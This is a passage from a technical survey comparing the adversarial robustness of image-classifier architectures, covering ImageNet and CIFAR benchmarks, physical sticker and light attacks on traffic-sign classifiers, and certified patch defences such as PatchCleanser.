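| Swin-L | Transformer | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

ResNet-101 is 20 points behind Swin-L, which has more than four times as many parameters. All four networks were trained against three-step PGD at 4/255, but ResNet-101 had a shorter schedule with an older optimiser, SGD, while the other three had 300 epochs with a newer one, AdamW, and stronger data augmentation. The table therefore cannot show how much of the 20-point gap comes from ResNet's architecture.

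ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are a much fairer comparison because they are nearly the same size and were trained similarly. Swin-L, the transformer, leads by 2.2 points on a sample of 1,000 images, where the sampling error for each network is about 1.5 points. In RobustBench's larger test, ConvNeXt-L scores 58.48% and Swin-L scores 59.56%, a gap of 1.1 points.

Two papers in the RobustBench tables, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) and *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), each trained both kinds of network. The second paper replaced each network's first layer with a short stack of convolutions.

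| Paper | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| *A Comprehensive Study* | ConvNeXt-L: 58.48% | Swin-L: 59.56% |
| *A Comprehensive Study* | ConvNeXt-B: 55.82% | Swin-B: 56.16% |
| *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* | ConvNeXt-B: 56.14% | ViT-B: 54.66% |
| *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* | ConvNeXt-T: 49.46% | ViT-S: 48.08% |

The largest gap is 1.5 points, and neither type scores higher in both comparisons. Results for Swin-B alone vary far more from one paper to another. RobustBench lists four versions, with robust accuracies of 38.30%, 51.56%, 55.90% and 56.16%, a range of almost 18 points. The three versions of ResNet-50 range from 26.24% to 34.96%.

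If a paper reports that its transformer beats an older ResNet-50 by 15 points, the training recipe could account for most or all of the difference. Architecture still matters, since Peng and colleagues gained nine points over ResNet-50 by changing the blocks and proportions of a network of similar size. But when training and size are similar, there is only weak evidence that transformers have a general advantage over convolutional networks, or the reverse.

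### The current records

Wide ResNets still lead on CIFAR-10. In the tables that Croce and colleagues maintain, WRN-94-16 keeps 73.71% accuracy under attacks with an L∞ budget of 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed it first in June 2026. The top ten are all wide ResNets, modified wide ResNets or combinations that include one, and the best transformer, XCiT-L12, is 43rd.

ImageNet has a different order. Swin-L leads with 59.68% at 4/255, and ConvNeXt-L is close behind.

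| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Most robust overall | WRN-94-16: 73.71% | Swin-L: 59.68% |
| Best wide ResNet or close variant | WRN-94-16: 73.71% (1st) | RaWideResNet-101-2: 48.94% (17th) |
| Best single ResNet of ordinary width | Pre-activation ResNet-18: 58.50% (36th) | ResNet-50: 34.96% (25th) |

The tables contain no VGG or DenseNet, and ResNeXt appears only in the corruption results. These gaps reflect which networks researchers choose to defend more than how robust those families could be. ConvNeXt descends from ResNet, which complicates any claim that the ResNet approach has fallen behind on ImageNet.

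The success of WRN-94-16 came from data as well as size. The study behind it, as described by Zimmerli and colleagues, trained wide ResNets on large sets of artificial images and found that robustness rose with both model size and the amount of data. It also projected that accuracy would level off near 90%, partly because some attacks change an image so much that people misclassify it too.

Bunzel points out that RobustBench is no longer complete, since its newest model dates from 2024. It doesn't include ViT-g, which beat the previous record on ImageNet by 11.4 points. If that record was the 59.56% of an earlier Swin-L, ViT-g would score about 71%.

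On CIFAR-10, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% accuracy under attack at 8/255, almost three points above WRN-94-16. Its network has had no adversarial training and makes random choices each time it processes an image. The attack was a version of AutoAttack that accounts for this randomness by averaging the gradient over 20 runs. RobustBench excludes randomised networks because randomness often makes gradients harder to use without making the network much more robust. The two records therefore come from different tests, and WRN-94-16 holds the one for deterministic networks.

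Some published records have also not lasted. Bunzel's 2026 comparison lists 75.28% for a version of WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse, an added step that suppresses small variations in a network's internal values. RobustBench's own table lists 73.10%, slightly below the figure for the same network without MeanSparse. For Swin-L with MeanSparse, Bunzel lists 62.12% and RobustBench 58.92%. Stronger attacks may explain the lower numbers, since RobustBench accepts outside evaluations that break a model more often than AutoAttack.

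### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without giving the accuracy of the same architecture under standard training. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* makes this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. The losses below are averages in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Clean accuracy of robust models | Loss against the same or a similar architecture | Loss against the best standard model |
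|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 7.59 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 3.50 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 17.47 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 8.52 | 17.88 |

Roughly half of the accuracy loss against the best standard model on ImageNet disappears when the architecture is the same. The rest arises because the most accurate standard models use other designs and often far more data. The loss also depends on the task, and is more than twice as high for CIFAR-100 as for CIFAR-10 under the same budget.

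Bunzel could not always find a standard version of the same network, so the comparison uses a related one for 94 models, such as WRN-40-8 for WRN-70-16. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss falls to 13.96 points, while the other losses barely change.

Even an exact match doesn't completely isolate the effect of adversarial training. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models in the L∞ group used additional data, which would tend to raise their clean accuracy and hide part of the drop in accuracy from adversarial training. On ImageNet, many of the standard accuracies come from torchvision's original training recipe. Its newer recipe would make the standard networks more accurate and the drop larger.

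The clean accuracy lost to adversarial training also varies within a single architecture. RobustBench lists a standard ResNet-50 with 76.52% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack. One adversarially trained version loses 12.5 points of clean accuracy and reaches 34.96% under attack. Another, trained with a faster method, does worse on both measures, losing 20.9 points and reaching only 26.24%.

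The average clean accuracy of newly published robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024. Better training probably explains part of that rise, but the only model from 2019 was a ResNet-50, and most of the later ones are much larger ConvNeXts and Swin transformers.

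## Traffic-sign classifiers attacked side by side

Most attacks described so far edit an image file, so the network receives exactly the pixels that the attacker chose. Such attacks also work on images of road signs. Tadessa, Iyangar and Chowdhury (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification*, trained a network with three convolutional layers on all 47 LISA classes and reached 84.93% accuracy. PGD with a budget of 0.05 (about 13 of 255 steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1) cut accuracy to 12.40%. But someone who wants to mislead a passing car can usually change only the sign or the light on it, and the pixels then depend on where the car is when its camera takes the picture.

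### What a sign attack has to survive

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) list the obstacles to physical attacks in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Distance, angle and lighting change as the car approaches. The attacker can't alter the background, whereas PGD normally changes the whole image. A change too faint for the camera to detect has no effect, and a printer can't reproduce every colour.

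Their method looks for a single pattern δ that works across many pictures of the same sign. It minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*).

The mask M is 1 where stickers may go and 0 elsewhere, and λ sets how heavily the method penalises large changes. Each xᵢ is a picture of the sign, either a photograph from a new position or a digitally altered copy, and Tᵢ turns and scales the pattern to match it. J is the loss for the wrong label y* that the attacker wants. NPS, the non-printability score, multiplies each colour's distances from all the colours the printer can make, then adds the results. If a printer had only black (0) and white (1), mid-grey would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and black would score 0 × 1 = 0.

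To choose the sticker positions, Eykholt and colleagues first optimised a pattern over the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated the changes in a few places. They then put the mask over those places. Many later attacks use expectation over transformation, a simpler method that averages over random digital rotations, shifts and brightness changes and needs no extra photographs.

Attacks with light have other limits. *RFLA* (2023) reflects sunlight or a torch beam onto an object through coloured plastic sheets, which limits the attacker to seven colours and white. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) mounts spinning infrared lights in front of a sign. People can't see the infrared light, but a camera without an infrared filter records a bright disc if its exposure lasts at least one full turn, which it doesn't in daylight.

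### LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN

Eykholt and colleagues released two sign classifiers. The smaller one, LISA-CNN, has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. They trained it on the 17 most common LISA signs, and it reached 91% accuracy. GTSRB-CNN is a larger, multi-scale network, meaning that its final layers also receive the output of earlier convolutions. It reached 95.7% accuracy. The researchers had no German stop signs to photograph, so they replaced those in GTSRB with American ones from LISA.

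They then put black and white stickers on a stop sign to make LISA-CNN classify it as "speed limit 45" and GTSRB-CNN classify it as "speed limit 80". In the stationary test, they photographed the sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. In the drive-by test, they filmed it from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. They cropped the sign by hand in both tests, and later also tried random crops.

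| Test of the sticker attack | LISA-CNN | GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary, target label | 100% | 80% |
| Drive-by, target label | 84.8% | 87.5% |
| Random crops, target label | 70% | 60% |
| Random crops, any wrong label | 90% | 100% |

Each network is easier to fool than the other in two of the four rows. The 20-point gap in the first row comes from only three photographs.

When the stationary attack succeeded, GTSRB-CNN gave the target label an average probability of about 90%, compared with 62% for LISA-CNN. The stickers fooled GTSRB-CNN less often, but it was more confident in the wrong label when they did. Later comparisons that report confidence instead of success rates can therefore rank the networks differently.

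The stickers also worked when another team tested them. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) reports a targeted success rate of 95.56% against the original LISA-CNN on newly photographed signs. LISA-CNN classified all of the unaltered signs in that set correctly, compared with 91% in the original test.

Results for "LISA-CNN" don't always refer to the same trained network. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) retrained the design on 16 classes, reached 98.69% accuracy, and measured robustness on only 40 stop signs. Tadessa and colleagues kept all 47 classes and reached only 84.93% with a similar number of layers, so the choice of classes may matter a good deal.

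LISA-CNN was still the only model attacked in *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025), which tests stickers on Street View images of signs. None of the 19 studies in Pavlitska and colleagues' 2023 survey attacked a ResNeXt.

### Eight networks on two datasets

Researchers had mostly attacked LISA-CNN with American signs and GTSRB-CNN with German ones, which mixed up the effect of the network with the effect of the data. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) separated the two effects in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* by training eight architectures on both datasets. Three were specialised sign classifiers: LISA-CNN, GTSRB-CNN and CNN-STN, which has modules that learn to straighten and rescale the image. The other five were general image classifiers.

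All eight networks used images 32 pixels wide and the same training settings. These are their accuracies without an attack:

| Network | Type | Parameters | LISA, 16 classes | GTSRB, 43 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Specialised | 0.7 million | 99.71% | 98.13% |
| GTSRB-CNN | Specialised | 16.6 million | 99.78% | 98.91% |
| CNN-STN | Specialised | 0.9 million | 99.85% | 99.43% |
| ResNet-18 | General | 11.2 million | 99.85% | 99.18% |
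| DenseNet-121 | General | 8.0 million | 99.63% | 98.09% |
| MobileNetV2 | General | 3.5 million | 99.71% | 98.36% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | General | 5.3 million | 99.34% | 98.73% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | General | 2.3 million | 99.27% | 96.06% |

These networks are almost equally accurate on LISA. Its test set has about 1,370 images, and the best network classifies only eight more of them correctly than the worst. ResNet-18 beats DenseNet-121 by three images on LISA, but by about 140 of the 12,600 test images on GTSRB. ResNet-18 ties for first on LISA and comes second on GTSRB, so general-purpose networks don't have to give up accuracy on signs.

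Pavlitska and colleagues left out VGG-16, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 because these networks have far more parameters than the specialised ones. That is true of the ImageNet version of VGG-16, but the smaller version that Guo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has 14.7 million parameters, fewer than GTSRB-CNN, and would have fitted the comparison.

The attack first finds a vulnerable area of the sign, then optimises a pattern inside it under random rotations, shifts and changes of colour and brightness. An "inconspicuous" version penalises bright colours so that the result looks like dirt or graffiti. A "visible" version drops that penalty. Pavlitska and colleagues attacked one stop sign and one speed-limit-30 sign per dataset. For the LISA stop sign, with "speed limit 45" as the target, five of the networks gave the target these probabilities:

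| Network | Inconspicuous attack | Visible attack |
|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 79.7% | 95.6% |
| CNN-STN | 88.6% | 99.99% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.9% | 89.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 35.4% | 90.3% |

MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 resisted both attacks. DenseNet-121 also resisted the inconspicuous attack on the LISA speed-limit sign, which it still labelled correctly with 79.2% confidence.

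Pavlitska and colleagues ran a physical test on the specialised networks only. They printed the altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. The table gives the share of attacks that produced the target label.

| Network | Training data | Inconspicuous attack | Visible attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | LISA | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB-CNN | LISA | 52.0% | 61.0% |
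| CNN-STN | LISA | 0% | 0% |
| LISA-CNN | GTSRB | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| GTSRB-CNN | GTSRB | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| CNN-STN | GTSRB | 0% | 100% |

### Are specialised classifiers easier to fool?

Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that the specialised networks are significantly more susceptible, but they base this on very few signs and largely on the networks' confidence scores. Their recommendation to test new attacks on a wider range of models is sound.

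ResNet-18's confidence in "speed limit 45" was only 30.9%, but that was higher than for any other label, so the attack worked. All five networks in the confidence table misclassified the stop sign under both attacks. Under the inconspicuous attack, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 had lower confidence in the wrong label than the other three networks, but most of that difference disappeared when the attacker could use bright colours.

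Low confidence may still be useful, since a car could ignore uncertain readings or combine several frames. But networks differ in confidence even without an attack. DenseNet-121's top label for the unaltered GTSRB stop sign had a probability of only 28%.

MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 support the conclusion better, because neither gave the attacker's label for the LISA stop sign. The inconspicuous attack fooled all three specialised networks and three of the five general ones. One photograph per network is not enough to establish a general rule about the two classes of architecture.

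Pavlitska and colleagues did not test the printed signs on a general network, so the results can't show how specialised and general networks compare. The specialised networks did differ greatly from one another. Among those trained on LISA, the attack success rate was 100% on LISA-CNN and zero on CNN-STN. Training LISA-CNN on GTSRB instead, with no change to its convolutional layers, cut the success rate of the inconspicuous attack from 100% to 1.7%. Pavlitska and colleagues attribute the greater vulnerability of LISA-trained networks to the smaller dataset.

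The CNN-STN results are also a reason not to rely on digital tests. Under the visible attack, the LISA-trained version assigned the target label with almost complete confidence when the image was fed directly to the network, but it never assigned that label to the printed sign. The pattern was nearly invisible, so printing and photographing the sign may have destroyed it.

LISA-CNN, the easiest to fool, doesn't use batch normalisation, while CNN-STN, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 all do. So although batch normalisation made VGG easier to fool on ImageNet, it doesn't explain the order here.

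### Patches around the edge

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, found a different order using a patch that follows the sign's outline and leaves the central symbol uncovered. They attacked GTSRB-CNN and three general networks. The success rate changed as the patch generator trained, so the table gives the lowest and highest rates over 100 passes through the data.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
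|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.09% | 44.1% | 80.1% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 98.39% | 31.4% | 84.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.40% | 40.4% | 89.2% |
| MobileNetV3 | 96.84% | 52.1% | 92.0% |

The specialised network's peak is between those of the two ResNets, and its minimum is the lowest of the four. MobileNetV3 was the easiest to fool, although the related MobileNetV2 had resisted attack in the earlier study.

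This ranking isn't very firm either. The test used 265 images, so GTSRB-CNN and ResNet-18 differ by about 14 images, and GTSRB-CNN and ResNet-50 by about 11. Comparing the highest rates also favours a network whose rate happened to be high in one pass. The rates for ResNet-50 and MobileNetV3 were still rising at the end, so a longer run might have put ResNet-50 above GTSRB-CNN.

Ji and colleagues also printed signs and photographed them from up to 1.5 metres away, using patches made on GTSRB-CNN. The success rate was 78.3% on GTSRB-CNN, 51.7% on ResNet-50, 46.7% on ResNet-18 and 43.3% on MobileNetV3. Because the attacks on the other three networks were transfer attacks, the higher rate on GTSRB-CNN does not show that specialised networks are weaker. In digital tests, few patches made on the general networks transferred to GTSRB-CNN, though patches transferred to other target networks at rates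 of up to 74.0%.

### Why the order changes

The two studies differ in almost everything except the idea of altering a sign.

| | Pavlitska and colleagues | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | LISA (16 classes) and GTSRB (43) | TSRD (58 classes) |
| Image width | 32 pixels | 128 pixels |
| Attacker's aim | One chosen wrong label | Any wrong label |
| Altered area | Vulnerable regions of the sign | A thin ring around the edge |
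| Signs attacked | One stop and one speed sign per dataset | 265 images in 53 classes |
| Main digital measure | Label and confidence | Success rate |

Data alone can make a large difference, as LISA-CNN's printed signs showed. Ji and colleagues also enlarged a training set from 4,170 images to about 10,000 by adding rotated, cropped, shifted and recoloured copies. These should help a network cope with changes in position and lighting, but nobody has measured whether they help ResNet-18 more than GTSRB-CNN.

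Image size affects both the attack and the network. The ring's width is 4% of the image, or about five pixels at Ji and colleagues' image size. On a 32-pixel image it would be little more than one pixel wide, leaving hardly any room for a pattern. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 in their ImageNet layouts also shrink each side of the feature grid 32-fold before the final layer, so a 32-pixel sign would end up as a single position and a 128-pixel sign as a 4×4 grid. These effects don't show up in clean accuracy. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that multi-scale classifiers for speed signs reached 98% with 32-pixel images and 98.5% with 128-pixel ones.

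The attacker's goal can also change the gap between classifiers. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit et al., 2025) simulated an infrared torch shining through a patterned film onto signs in near darkness. When the attack had to make a stop sign read as a particular speed limit, it succeeded 76.4% of the time on GTSRB-CNN and 98.5% on LISA-CNN. When it could make any sign read as any other, the rates were 95.1% and 98.0%. GTSRB-CNN therefore looks much harder to fool than LISA-CNN in the first test but only slightly harder in the second. Its 43 classes may be part of the reason, since the attacker has more wrong labels to avoid.

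*RFLA* reports the opposite ranking for the same two designs. In a digital test on 200 stop signs, simulated triangles of coloured light made LISA-CNN mislabel 68.5% of the signs and GTSRB-CNN mislabel 100%. Hexagons raised LISA-CNN's error rate to 97.5%.

Zimmer and colleagues also tried their attack on four architectures all trained on GTSRB, counting any wrong label as a success. This is a fairer test of whether GTSRB-CNN is unusually weak. The second column averages the results of attacks made on the other three networks.

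| Victim | Attack made on the victim | Attack made on another network |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB-CNN | 95.2% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.6% | 76.0% |
| Swin | 97.1% | 60.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 97.2% | 60.3% |

GTSRB-CNN was, if anything, slightly harder to fool than the general networks when the attacker could query it directly. Zimmer and colleagues conclude that success is independent of architecture. The first column fits that conclusion, but every rate there is so close to 100% that a real difference would be hard to see. In the second column, attacks on ResNet-50 and GTSRB-CNN succeeded 11 to 16 percentage points more often than attacks on Swin and ConvNeXt, so the choice of network seems to matter when the attacker lacks access to it.

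### VGG and ResNeXt on signs

There is little evidence on VGG and ResNeXt. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) reports that VGG-16 scores 97.34% on unaltered GTSRB images. With a perturbation budget of 0.03, FGSM lowers this score by less than one percentage point and PGD lowers it by 41 points. The other networks tested were AlexNet and EfficientNet-B0, so the results don't compare VGG with ResNet, ResNeXt or DenseNet.

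*RFLA* covers VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and ResNeXt, but with ImageNet pictures instead of signs. Its comparison with two older patch attacks is still useful, because it shows how much the order depends on the attack:

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPA, a patch with a fixed texture | 36.0% | 66.1% | 40.0% | 24.7% |
| DAPatch, a patch of adjustable shape | 71.6% | 74.3% | 79.3% | 73.7% |
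| RFLA, triangles of coloured light | 97.8% | 98.1% | 97.2% | 97.2% |

ResNet-50 looks by far the weakest under TPA, and DenseNet-121 does under DAPatch. Under the strongest attack, all four networks are within a point of one another. ResNeXt-50 did over 40 points better than ResNet-50 under TPA, and that result alone might have suggested that ResNeXt's parallel paths protect it.

Kühr and colleagues provide the best test of VGG and ResNeXt on traffic signs. They trained VGG-16, ResNet-50, ResNet-152, ResNeXt-101, two ConvNeXts and a vision transformer on GTSRB, and attacked all of them with the spinning infrared display. They used a simulation to choose the display's position for ResNet-50 and the smaller ConvNeXt, then showed the same recordings to the other networks.

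Which networks were easiest to fool varied from scene to scene. With a 30 cm disc in front of a stop sign 10 metres away, the attack fooled ResNet-152 and ResNeXt-101 in every frame and VGG-16 in 0.8% of frames. With a 15 cm display showing two wedges in front of a speed-limit-30 sign at the same distance, it fooled VGG-16 in 88.2% of frames, ResNeXt-101 in 46.1% and ResNet-152 in 0.2%. Each figure comes from a 30-second video of one fixed scene, so its hundreds of frames may be worth little more than one observation.

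They also drove a car towards the speed-limit sign five times in an indoor car park, at up to 10 km/h, with the 15 cm display attached. These drives covered many distances, so they probably give a better average, though still for only one sign and one display.

| Network | Average success rate | Range over five drives |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, base | 39.4% | 23.1–60.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 44.7% | 28.2–64.2% |
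| VGG-16 | 67.3% | 59.0–75.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.8% | 72.4–92.9% |
| ConvNeXt, small | 81.9% | 79.0–86.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 83.8% | 74.4–98.2% |
| Vision transformer | 83.8% | 72.8–94.9% |

In this test, a network's family was a poor predictor of how easily the display would fool it. The two ResNets are 37 points apart, with VGG-16 between them, and the two ConvNeXts are 43 points apart, while ResNeXt-101 is only two points from ResNet-152. Depth is not a reliable predictor across studies either, because the deeper ResNet was easier to fool here but harder to fool with Ji and colleagues' edge patches. A display also does not necessarily fool the network used to position it most. Kühr and colleagues positioned the small displays using ResNet-50, but ResNet-50 was not the easiest network to fool.

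## Defending traffic-sign networks against patches, shadows and light

The ranking of networks by robustness changes so often from one sign attack to the next that picking a different network is an unreliable defence. Two defences from 2026 change how a network is trained without changing its layers. Mask-aware training, from November, prepares a classifier for an older defence called PatchCleanser, which can prove that no small sticker will change the classifier's answer. LAMDA, from August, trains image features to match written descriptions of signs. The evidence for LAMDA comes from tests against shadows, light and stickers rather than from a proof.

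### Double masking

A sticker changes only the pixels it covers, so hiding it removes its effect, but the defender doesn't know where it is. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) therefore blanks out a square of the image in many positions and compares the classifier's predictions. The defence works with any image classifier. It assumes a single square patch no larger than a size set in advance, but the patch can be anywhere and look like anything.

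Every possible patch must fit completely inside at least one mask. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, the masks need a width of at least

p + s − 1.

In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) assumed a patch covering 2.4% of the image, or 5×5 pixels on a 32-pixel sign. Their masks are 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 pixels wide and start 5 pixels apart, so at least one mask covers the whole patch wherever it is placed. For example, a patch starting at pixel 4 fits under the mask covering pixels 0 to 8, and a patch starting at pixel 5 fits under the next mask, which covers pixels 5 to 13. Six positions in each direction give 36 masks.

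PatchCleanser then classifies an image as follows:

1. It applies each of the 36 masks on its own. If the classifier gives the same label every time, PatchCleanser returns that label.
2. Otherwise it notes the most common label and looks at each mask that produced a different one. It leaves that mask in place and adds every mask in the set as a second mask.
3. If the label stays the same under all the second masks, PatchCleanser returns it.
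4. If no minority label passes this test, PatchCleanser returns the most common label.

### Why agreement proves the answer

To certify a clean image with a known label, PatchCleanser tests the classifier on 666 masked copies, one for each of the 36 masks and one for each of their 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs. If the classifier labels all 666 correctly, no patch within the limit can make PatchCleanser return a wrong label for that image.

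The proof relies on the fact that once a mask covers the patch, the patched image is identical to the clean image under the same mask. The classifier has already labelled that masked image correctly. PatchCleanser could return a wrong label in only three ways, and each is impossible:

- All 36 single masks could agree on a wrong label. But at least one of them covers the patch and gives the right label.
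- A wrong minority label could pass the second round. But one of the second masks covers the patch and gives the right label, which breaks the agreement.
- The most common label could be wrong and win by default. But then the right label is in the minority, and it comes from a mask that covers the patch. It stays the same under every second mask, so PatchCleanser would have returned it before reaching the default.

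This argument holds for any classifier architecture, but the architecture can affect the certified accuracy, which is the share of images that pass all 666 checks.

### The hidden digit

Speed-limit signs for 30, 50 and 80 differ only in their first digit. A mask over that digit leaves a red circle and a zero. In a test by Saxena and colleagues, a normally trained network with five convolutional layers had an error of about 3% when a mask covered the border of the sign, but between 50% and 59% under each of the four central masks. None of the 651 speed-limit images in the test passed all the checks.

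The masks cause part of the problem, since each hides 81 pixels to cover a patch of 25. Smaller masks would work if there were more of them. Masks spaced one pixel apart could be 5 pixels wide, but a 32-pixel sign would then need 784 masks and 307,720 checks. Xiang and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet with a vision transformer and a patch covering 2% of the image. Going from 4 masks to 36 raised certified accuracy from 44.3% to 62.2%, but it also raised the average time per image from 79 to 672 milliseconds, compared with 17 milliseconds for the undefended transformer.

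*PatchCensor* (2021) argues that recovering the right label can be impossible when a patch hides the important part of an image, and proposes proving only that the system will detect an attack. A driver-assistance system could then hand control back to the driver. Xiang and colleagues object that an attacker could trigger such a system's alerts constantly, which is a serious problem in a driverless car.

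### Training on masked signs

Mask-aware training places two masks on every training image and teaches the classifier to predict the sign's correct label. The training program picks one mask at random from all 36. It picks the other from the 16 central positions half the time and from all 36 otherwise, so that mask is central in about 72% of cases. The training doesn't change the masks or the checks, so the proof still applies.

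Saxena and colleagues tested only two architectures, the five-layer network and ResNet-50, on 2,000 GTSRB images. They also attacked each image with a patch computed against the undefended network.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy with PatchCleanser | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under the tested patch, undefended → with PatchCleanser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network | Normal | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% → 72.8% |
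| Five-layer network | Mask-aware | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% → 80.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Normal | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% → 74.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Mask-aware | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% → 85.7% |

Mask-aware training raised certified accuracy by 52 points for the small network and 55 for ResNet-50, leaving a gap of only 6.5 points between them. Architecture may not explain all of that gap, because ResNet-50 had 128-pixel images, weights already trained on ImageNet, and 32 times as many parameters. Saxena and colleagues also trained each version only once.

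They don't report how many speed-limit signs the retrained networks certify. Training can't restore a digit that a mask hides completely, so a large part of the 60% may come from signs that are easier to recognise by shape, colour or remaining symbols.

The starting point of 4.8% also probably exaggerates the improvement over PatchCleanser. Xiang and colleagues normally fine-tune their classifiers with Cutout, which blanks out random squares in the training images, but the baseline on signs was trained without it.

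### House numbers as a comparison

The SVHN dataset of house-number photographs gives some idea of how Cutout might work on speed-limit signs, because both require the classifier to read digits. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compares Cutout with a harsher method, Greedy Cutout. Greedy Cutout tries the defence's masks on each training image, keeps the one that raises the loss most, and then looks for the second mask that raises it most when added to the first. This resembles adversarial training, but with masks instead of pixel changes.

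The table gives certified accuracy on SVHN for a patch of 2.4% and 36 masks. The ResNet is a 50-layer pre-activation version.

| Study | Training | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | Normal | 0.9% | 18.4% |
| Xiang and colleagues | Cutout | 65.3% | 71.7% |
| Saha and colleagues | Cutout | 55.5% | 67.5% |
| Saha and colleagues | Greedy Cutout | 67.5% | 76.8% |

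The normally trained ResNet fails almost completely, as it did on signs, and ordinary Cutout fixes most of the problem, so Cutout would probably have produced a good part of the gain on GTSRB too. Saha and colleagues also trained the ResNet on random masks from the defence's set, which is close to mask-aware training without the preference for the centre. This gave 56.7%, about the same as Cutout. Choosing the worst masks helped much more and might also do so for signs.

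The transformer is ahead in every row, so the choice of network matters here. But it has more than three times as many parameters as a 50-layer ResNet, and its lead ranges from 6 to 18 points depending on the training. A ResNet trained with Greedy Cutout matched the transformer trained with Cutout. The two studies' results for a ResNet trained with Cutout differ by almost ten points, which is more than the transformer's lead over the ResNet when both were trained with Cutout in the earlier study.

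Transformers also improved an older kind of certified defence, in which a network classifies many small parts of an image and the most common prediction becomes the label. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) report in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* that a leading earlier method had a certified accuracy of 13.9% on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the image. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) list 38.3% in *MRCert* for the transformer version at the same patch size.

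### Matching signs to descriptions

A certificate for small patches does not protect against a shadow across half a sign. LAMDA (Language-Anchored Model for Direction Alignment) is meant to help with a wider range of attacks. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) first had a vision-language model describe each training sign in a sentence, which might mention a white sign with a red border and the number 50. A separate text model turned the descriptions into vectors, which they averaged to get one for each class. They made a second set of vectors from the class names.

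During training, a small extra network converts the image features into a vector t of the same length as the text vectors. With e_c as the description vector for class c, the score for that class is

t · e_c / τ,

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the scores differ. One added loss, L_align, is low when the correct description scores well above the others. Another, L_names, uses the similarity between class names to set softer targets for the classifier, so that "speed limit 50" is closer to "speed limit 80" than to "no entry". The total is

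L = L_labels + λ · L_align + μ · L_names,

where L_labels is the ordinary classification loss and both weights are 1 in the main tests. After training, the text vectors and the extra network are no longer needed, so LAMDA adds no computation in the car. The training uses no attacked images.

The table gives accuracy under three attacks, with normal training and with LAMDA. The shadow attack darkens a polygon on the sign, the light attack simulates sunlight, headlights or reflections, and the third is the 2017 sticker attack.

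| Data | Network | Shadow | Light | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 61.4% → 73.9% | 75.8% → 79.4% | 50.4% → 54.8% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-34 | 56.7% → 65.9% | 73.8% → 76.1% | 55.3% → 60.4% |
| GTSRB | Swin-T | 71.1% → 74.4% | 75.6% → 76.6% | 66.9% → 69.1% |
| GTSRB | ViT-B/16 | 68.1% → 76.3% | 71.1% → 75.4% | 58.9% → 60.8% |
| LISA | ResNet-18 | 61.6% → 66.3% | 48.4% → 50.9% | 51.5% → 55.1% |
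| LISA | ResNet-34 | 58.4% → 64.8% | 42.3% → 55.5% | 56.8% → 64.6% |
| LISA | Swin-T | 60.5% → 65.1% | 40.8% → 52.1% | 53.0% → 55.1% |
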